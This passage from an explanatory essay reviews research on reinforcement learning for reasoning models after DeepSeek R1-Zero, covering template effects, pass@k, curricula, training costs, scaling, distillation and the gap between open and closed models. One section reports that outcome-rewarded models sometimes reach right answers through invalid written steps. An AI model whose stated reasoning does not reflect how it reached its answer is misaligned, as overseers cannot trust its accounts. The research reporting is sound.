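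Qwen models are also unusual before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on questions from five benchmarks, and it averaged 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 38.2% with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training text, which would make the model behave as if it had already had supervised fine-tuning.

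The choice of template therefore changes how much reinforcement learning appears to achieve. After Liu and colleagues trained this model with Qwen's template, it scored 51.4%, which is 25 points higher than the untrained model with the same template but only 13 points higher than the untrained model with no template. Training a smaller Qwen model on grade-school questions alone nearly doubled its score on much harder tests. This is easier to explain if the training restored an existing ability than if it taught new mathematics.

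This problem affects the many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with Qwen models more than R1-Zero itself. Of the models Liu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question given without a template, as expected of a pure base model.

Liu and colleagues also varied pre-training directly. They further pre-trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on mathematical text and another on both that text and a set of concatenated questions and answers. They then trained both copies and the original model with Dr. GRPO.

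| Base model | Average score before reinforcement learning | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With more mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With mathematical text and joined questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The third model had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest after it. A base model's initial score can be a poor predictor of its performance after training, perhaps because an unfamiliar template hides what the model can do.

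Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can make the final model worse. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general set of instructions and answers, then trained it with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its best average score was 49.6% without fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 fine-tuning steps, 38.9% after 200 and 34.4% after 1,000. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions to mathematics problems also improved the model's initial performance but lowered the peak it reached during reinforcement learning. These results support DeepSeek's decision to skip supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero, at least when the available examples are short. The experiments did not test long examples like those in R1's cold start.

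### Building new abilities from old ones

Nobody outside a model's developer knows exactly what was in its pre-training text, so it is hard to say whether reinforcement learning has given the model a new ability or uncovered one it already had. Two groups avoided this problem by pre-training small models on data they generated themselves.

Zhang and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems and controlled how many operations each required. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if both the steps and the answer were right.

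On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard.

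Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains much of the disagreement over pass@k. Yue and colleagues found their crossover on standard mathematics and programming tests, which resemble material that base models have seen often. Studies that report new abilities tend to use tasks that pre-training covers poorly.

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a base model may need only a little pre-training on a kind of problem for reinforcement learning to build on it. They pre-trained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another kind, and then used reinforcement learning on both. The models could not transfer their skill to the second kind of story if it made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, but they could if it made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

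In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied what such a model learns. They pre-trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. For example, if one rule turns "bc" into "a" and another turns "ae" into "c," the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a." They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

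The pre-trained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, going straight from "bae" to "a," which never appeared in the pre-training data. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could confirm that the merged steps were valid. Merged steps started becoming more common around training step 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about step 12,500, so most of the change would not have appeared in a shorter run.

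In an experiment, GRPO was compared with rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method in which the model imitates its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved results faster at first but soon stopped helping, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including wrong steps that did no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages a bad step that appears more often in failed answers than in successful ones.

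The result also held in a pre-trained language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time and then applied GRPO. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve gate by gate, with 40 problems at each level. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any, even within 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 test circuits, the GRPO-trained model also correctly used a shortcut that the training problems had never required.

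These solutions were new for practical purposes, but the model built them from steps it had already learned. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of string reductions in pre-training the same but made them less likely to follow one another, the model learned far fewer merged steps. Better reasoning was also shorter in this setup because the token limit ruled out long solutions, whereas R1-Zero had room for far longer ones.

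Evidence from ordinary mathematics is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Mistral-Small-24B's pass@k by 13 to 30 points for every $k$ they tried up to 128, and the base model showed no sign of catching up. The model initially scored only 0.5% on AIME 2024, so it had more room to improve than the Qwen models in which Yue and colleagues found a crossover. Some of the gain could also come from learning to give a usable answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains in *ProRL* came on synthetic tasks that pre-training had hardly covered, which fits their own explanation.

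### Why the training data need easy problems

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved for a simple case that outcome rewards can teach step-by-step reasoning if the training data include enough easy problems. Their model receives the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, along with a starting point on one of them, and must name the last point of that chain. It can write down any number of intermediate points, and it earns a reward only if it reaches the correct last point.

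Before training, the model has a slight preference for moving forward but sometimes jumps elsewhere. After a long jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump and $q$ is the chance of success without one, the overall chance of success is

$$(1-h)\,q+\tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose each step avoids a long jump 90% of the time and $q=1$. From three steps away, the model avoids all long jumps about 73% of the time and succeeds about 86% of the time. From 50 steps away, it avoids them only 0.5% of the time, and its success rate is barely above one half. A slightly stronger preference for moving forward would noticeably raise the success rate from three steps away but hardly affect the rate from 50, so only the easy problem gives the training a useful signal.

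Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if enough training problems start near the end of the chain, the model learns to follow the chain one link at a time and can then follow it from any distance. Training time grows with the square of the chain's length. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length. Training leads to the direct route even though wandering back and forth along the correct chain would eventually earn the same reward.

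The proof covers a transformer with a single simplified layer and assumes the initial preference for moving forward, so it does not show that rewards can create reasoning from nothing. The effect also appeared in a real language model when Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15. Training only on that level gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mix of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it included no problems as hard as the test. Training on only very easy problems did not work.

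R1-Zero's math training questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, and its base model could already solve some competition problems. The questions therefore probably had the mix of difficulty needed according to these results.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to train a model on problems it could not yet solve. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, half just within that limit and half just beyond it. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, trained it with GRPO on a suitable range of problems, and repeated the process twice.

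Across five models, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Each model had only about 60 worked solutions, but R1-Zero had none, so the result is better evidence about combining imitation with rewards than about rewards alone.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

An outcome reward ignores the reasoning steps, so a model could write steps that don't affect its answer. Some tasks, though, require written steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably name the end of an arbitrarily long chain without writing intermediate steps. Written steps aren't guaranteed to be necessary for ordinary mathematics problems, since a model may do part of the calculation internally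 or recognize the answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on outcome rewards sometimes reached correct answers through invalid steps. When they added a reward for correct steps, these errors became less common, and pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 points. Their check may be too strict, because it compares each solution with a single reference and can penalize a model for leaving out a step. But if a written step is actually wrong and the final answer is right, the model cannot have reached the answer by following its written reasoning.

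Invalid steps are less of a problem where they usually lead to wrong answers. In the string-rewriting task, GRPO kept invalid steps rare even though Abdulsalam and colleagues rewarded only the format and the final letter. R1-Zero's problems were much more varied, so a correct answer alone does not show that its chain of thought explains how the model reached that answer.

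## What R1 was taken to show about scaling and the spread of capability

In early 2025, forecasters and policy writers concluded from R1 that reinforcement learning was cheap enough for developers to scale up very quickly, that longer thinking was another way to use more computation to get better answers, and that rivals could match the leading companies quickly and at little cost. DeepSeek's training costs matter to the first and third conclusions.

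### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $202,000. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* adds $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 for training R1, which brings the total to $294,000. The base model cost about twenty times as much, $5.6 million by DeepSeek's figure. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), that figure challenged common assumptions about the resources that frontier AI needs.

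These sums cover computing time for the final models and their data. They leave out salaries, annotators, the unsuccessful attempts with smaller models, the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older chips, and the cost of owning enough hardware to do research. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. R1-Zero's run used about 1% of that number. The $294,000 is therefore closer to what another lab would pay to repeat the work, if it already had the base model and the method, than to what DeepSeek paid to find out that the method worked.

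Amodei also disputes the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he writes, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was enough worse than the American models of a year earlier to account for another twofold difference in cost. A model that cost an eighth as much would then have been on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which is a smaller drop than the trend.

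Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and both factors are Amodei's own guesses. But SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, also finds that V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. That fits Amodei's description of V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older.

Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, relied on Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, or 20% as much as training the base model, and generated about 2 trillion tokens. The estimate was much too high. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Even if every answer had reached the final limit of 65,536 tokens, the total would have been 350 billion tokens, and R1's own reinforcement learning took less than half as much computing time as R1-Zero's. R1-Zero's run cost under 4% as much as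 training the base model, so by DeepSeek's numbers, reinforcement learning had more room to grow than forecasters had thought.

### How much room reinforcement learning had to grow

Amodei argued that AI had reached a "crossover point" where every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. In a newsletter on the promise of reasoning models, Epoch AI drew a similar conclusion from Erdil's estimate and expected much better results soon.

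The argument depends on reinforcement learning being a small part of the total training cost. Suppose pre-training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, and a developer repeatedly increases spending on reinforcement learning tenfold.

| Reinforcement learning | Total with pre-training | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
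| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase is almost free, but by the fourth the developer is paying nearly ten times as much for the whole model.

Epoch AI's analysis of how far reasoning models can scale estimated a timeline for this process. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training computation as its predecessor, o1, and had released it only four months after o1. If tenfold increases continued every few months, the computation used for reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs in perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems, that the gains might not carry over to subjects without checkable answers, and that the experiments needed to find a good recipe might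 cost far more than the final run.

At least one company seems to have scaled up reinforcement learning quickly. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and argues that, by November 2025, the period when reinforcement learning could be scaled up with relatively little extra computation was nearly over.

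Ord's case rests mostly on the charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. When OpenAI gave o1 100 times as much computation for answering, its AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase brings about 30 points in the first case and 16.5 in the second. A 60-point gain from reinforcement learning would then require an increase of

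$$10^{60/16.5}\approx 4{,}300\text{-fold}$$

A later chart, on which the score rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, implies that the increase needed is about 7,400-fold. Ord rounds this to 10,000, so his rule that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference slightly overstates the reinforcement learning required. He finds a similar ratio between successive models. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

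Ord estimated that developers had by then scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply those total costs by about a million, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. He allowed that scaling by a further 10 or 100 times might produce one or two more jumps.

The cost calculation is hard to dispute, but the estimate of returns is less certain. It comes mainly from one company's charts and from benchmarks capped at 100%. It also describes the gains from adding computation to a given method, while developers keep improving their algorithms, base models and training problems. Amodei expects such improvements to keep making each dollar of training more productive.

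R1-Zero's training curve contributes little to this debate. Epoch AI pointed out that the model's accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, as a scaling law would predict. But later steps used far more computation than early ones because the model's answers had grown longer, and DeepSeek doubled the token limit near the end. DeepSeek also published only one run, and establishing a scaling law for reinforcement learning would require several with different amounts of computation.

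AI systems have gone far beyond competition problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*, and a month later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found with the company's model Claude. Small base models can overtake their trained versions when both are given many attempts, but given these proofs, that cannot mean such systems have a low practical limit. The proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

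### Whether longer thinking explains the higher scores

OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed accuracy rising steadily with the computation the model used to answer. Many readers took R1's long chains of thought as confirmation that this kind of inference scaling works. However, DeepSeek's main evidence is a comparison between two different models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 output tokens. The models also differ in their base models, data and training, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra tokens helped.

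R1 also uses more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones. DeepSeek presents this as an advantage over methods that use the same number on every question, although R1 still sometimes overthinks simple ones. To measure how much extra tokens improve accuracy, a researcher has to keep the model and the problems the same and change only the number of tokens allowed. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones can be misleading because the long answers tend to be for harder problems. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems using 3,000 tokens each and 30% of hard problems using 15,000. A chart of all its answers would show accuracy falling with length, even if extra thinking helped on every problem.

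DeepSeek gave GPT-4o more computation by taking a majority vote over 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem. This raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, compared with 79.8% for a single answer from R1. If GPT-4o's answers were about as long as on the other competition problems, 64 of them would contain some 45,000 tokens, about five times R1's average. A later attempt cannot correct an earlier one, and GPT-4o rarely gave the correct answer often enough for it to win the vote. R1-Zero, which was right much more often, gained nearly nine points from voting. Voting was a poor use of extra computation for GPT-4o, but the result does not show what the same model could do with one much longer attempt.

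Ord has more direct evidence from Epoch AI's tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, at different token budgets. Its score on a version of AIME rose by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Sonnet 3.6, which had no reasoning training and was probably the model Anthropic derived 3.7 from, used far fewer tokens and scored only slightly below that trend. Ord concludes that most of 3.7's improvement over 3.6 came from using about 30 times as many tokens, with a smaller gain from better reasoning at the same length.

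That division understates the importance of training, since Ord himself credits reinforcement learning with making the longer chains of thought productive. It does explain where the costs fall. He estimates that early reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train, but using 30 times as many tokens makes each answer about 30 times as expensive.

### How R1's abilities spread

DeepSeek released R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a license that allows almost any use. Within a week, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model, after controlling for style, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models. Anyone with enough hardware could run a leading reasoning model. But people can download R1 without knowing how to build it, so the spread of its weights is not evidence that other developers could build a similar model.

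The method also spread through DeepSeek's description of it. Amodei thought that R1 had probably been very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, and that several companies could make similar models if they started from a strong base. The experiments on small models support the need for a strong base. Even DeepSeek got only 47.0% on AIME 2024 when it applied R1-Zero's method to a base model with 32 billion parameters.

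DeepSeek trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families to imitate R1's outputs, a process known as distillation, by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 samples it had made for R1. The distilled version of the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, more than 25 points higher than a version of the same base trained only with reinforcement learning.

Distillation was also very cheap. The samples average 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and assuming chips run at 30% of their maximum speed, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours, or $3,000 to $5,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. This estimate excludes the cost of R1, the model being imitated.

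Other companies combined distillation with reinforcement learning. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on data generated by R1, then used 140,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which would cost about $280,000 at $2 an hour. According to Epoch AI, the model's scores were comparable to R1's and o1's, and the reinforcement learning used less than 1% of the computation used to train its original base model. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, then applied only 90 steps of reinforcement learning. These models show how cheaply a company could build a reasoning model once it had a strong base model and another reasoning model to learn from. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because some of their ability came from another model's worked examples.

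### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

If distillation works this well, R1 might itself have been distilled from OpenAI's outputs, as reports in January 2025 suggested. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples. It also says in the appendices of *DeepSeek-R1* that it did not intentionally include synthetic OpenAI data in the "cooldown," the last phase of pre-training, and that all the text in that phase came from the web.

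OpenAI's o1 would have been a poor source of worked reasoning because, as Amodei points out, it showed users only the final answer. R1 shows its whole chain of thought, so it is much easier to imitate. DeepSeek could still have used o1's final answers as an answer key for reinforcement learning, but it reports that its mathematical training questions came from competitions held before 2023, for which answers would usually have been available already. Large-scale copying of o1's reasoning is therefore unlikely, though this evidence doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs in other ways. Amodei takes no position on the accusation.

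The argument is now about newer Chinese models. In the Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) describes a campaign by American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI against distillation. Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defenses, and some observers took this as proof that the companies had depended on copying. 佘 regards Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as a counterexample. One release so soon afterward is weak evidence against copying, because Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defenses improved, but a two-month gap between flagship models is also weak evidence for copying.

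### Export controls and the gap between open and closed models

Policy writers mostly asked whether American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China still made sense. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the restrictions might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei came to the opposite conclusion because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models, so the number of chips would matter as much as before. He thought the most advanced AI would need millions of chips.

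R1 is a poor test of either view. The United States did not ban exports of the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek probably got its chips legally before then. R1-Zero's training run also needed only 512 of them. Controls that could keep a country from buying millions of chips might still have no effect on a project of that size.

The later record is more informative about how quickly abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days between the release of its weights and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index. R1's lag was 130 days, counting back to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind in July 2024. More recently, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

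These numbers show no steady trend, and R1 does not stand out in them as an unusual breakthrough for open models. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds instead that the gap was smallest around R1's release. It also finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

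On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. That is close to the average lag of four months that Epoch AI has measured on its own index since January 2026, up slightly from its earlier estimate of three months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

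Amodei expected that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only briefly, until the leaders spent more. Nearly two years later, several developers of open models are still only months behind on general benchmarks, so his prediction looks too pessimistic about the followers. Their short lag doesn't show that keeping up was cheap, because benchmark scores don't measure what Moonshot, Z.ai or Amazon spent, and R1's $294,000 was the cost of an early and unusually cheap stage of reinforcement learning.
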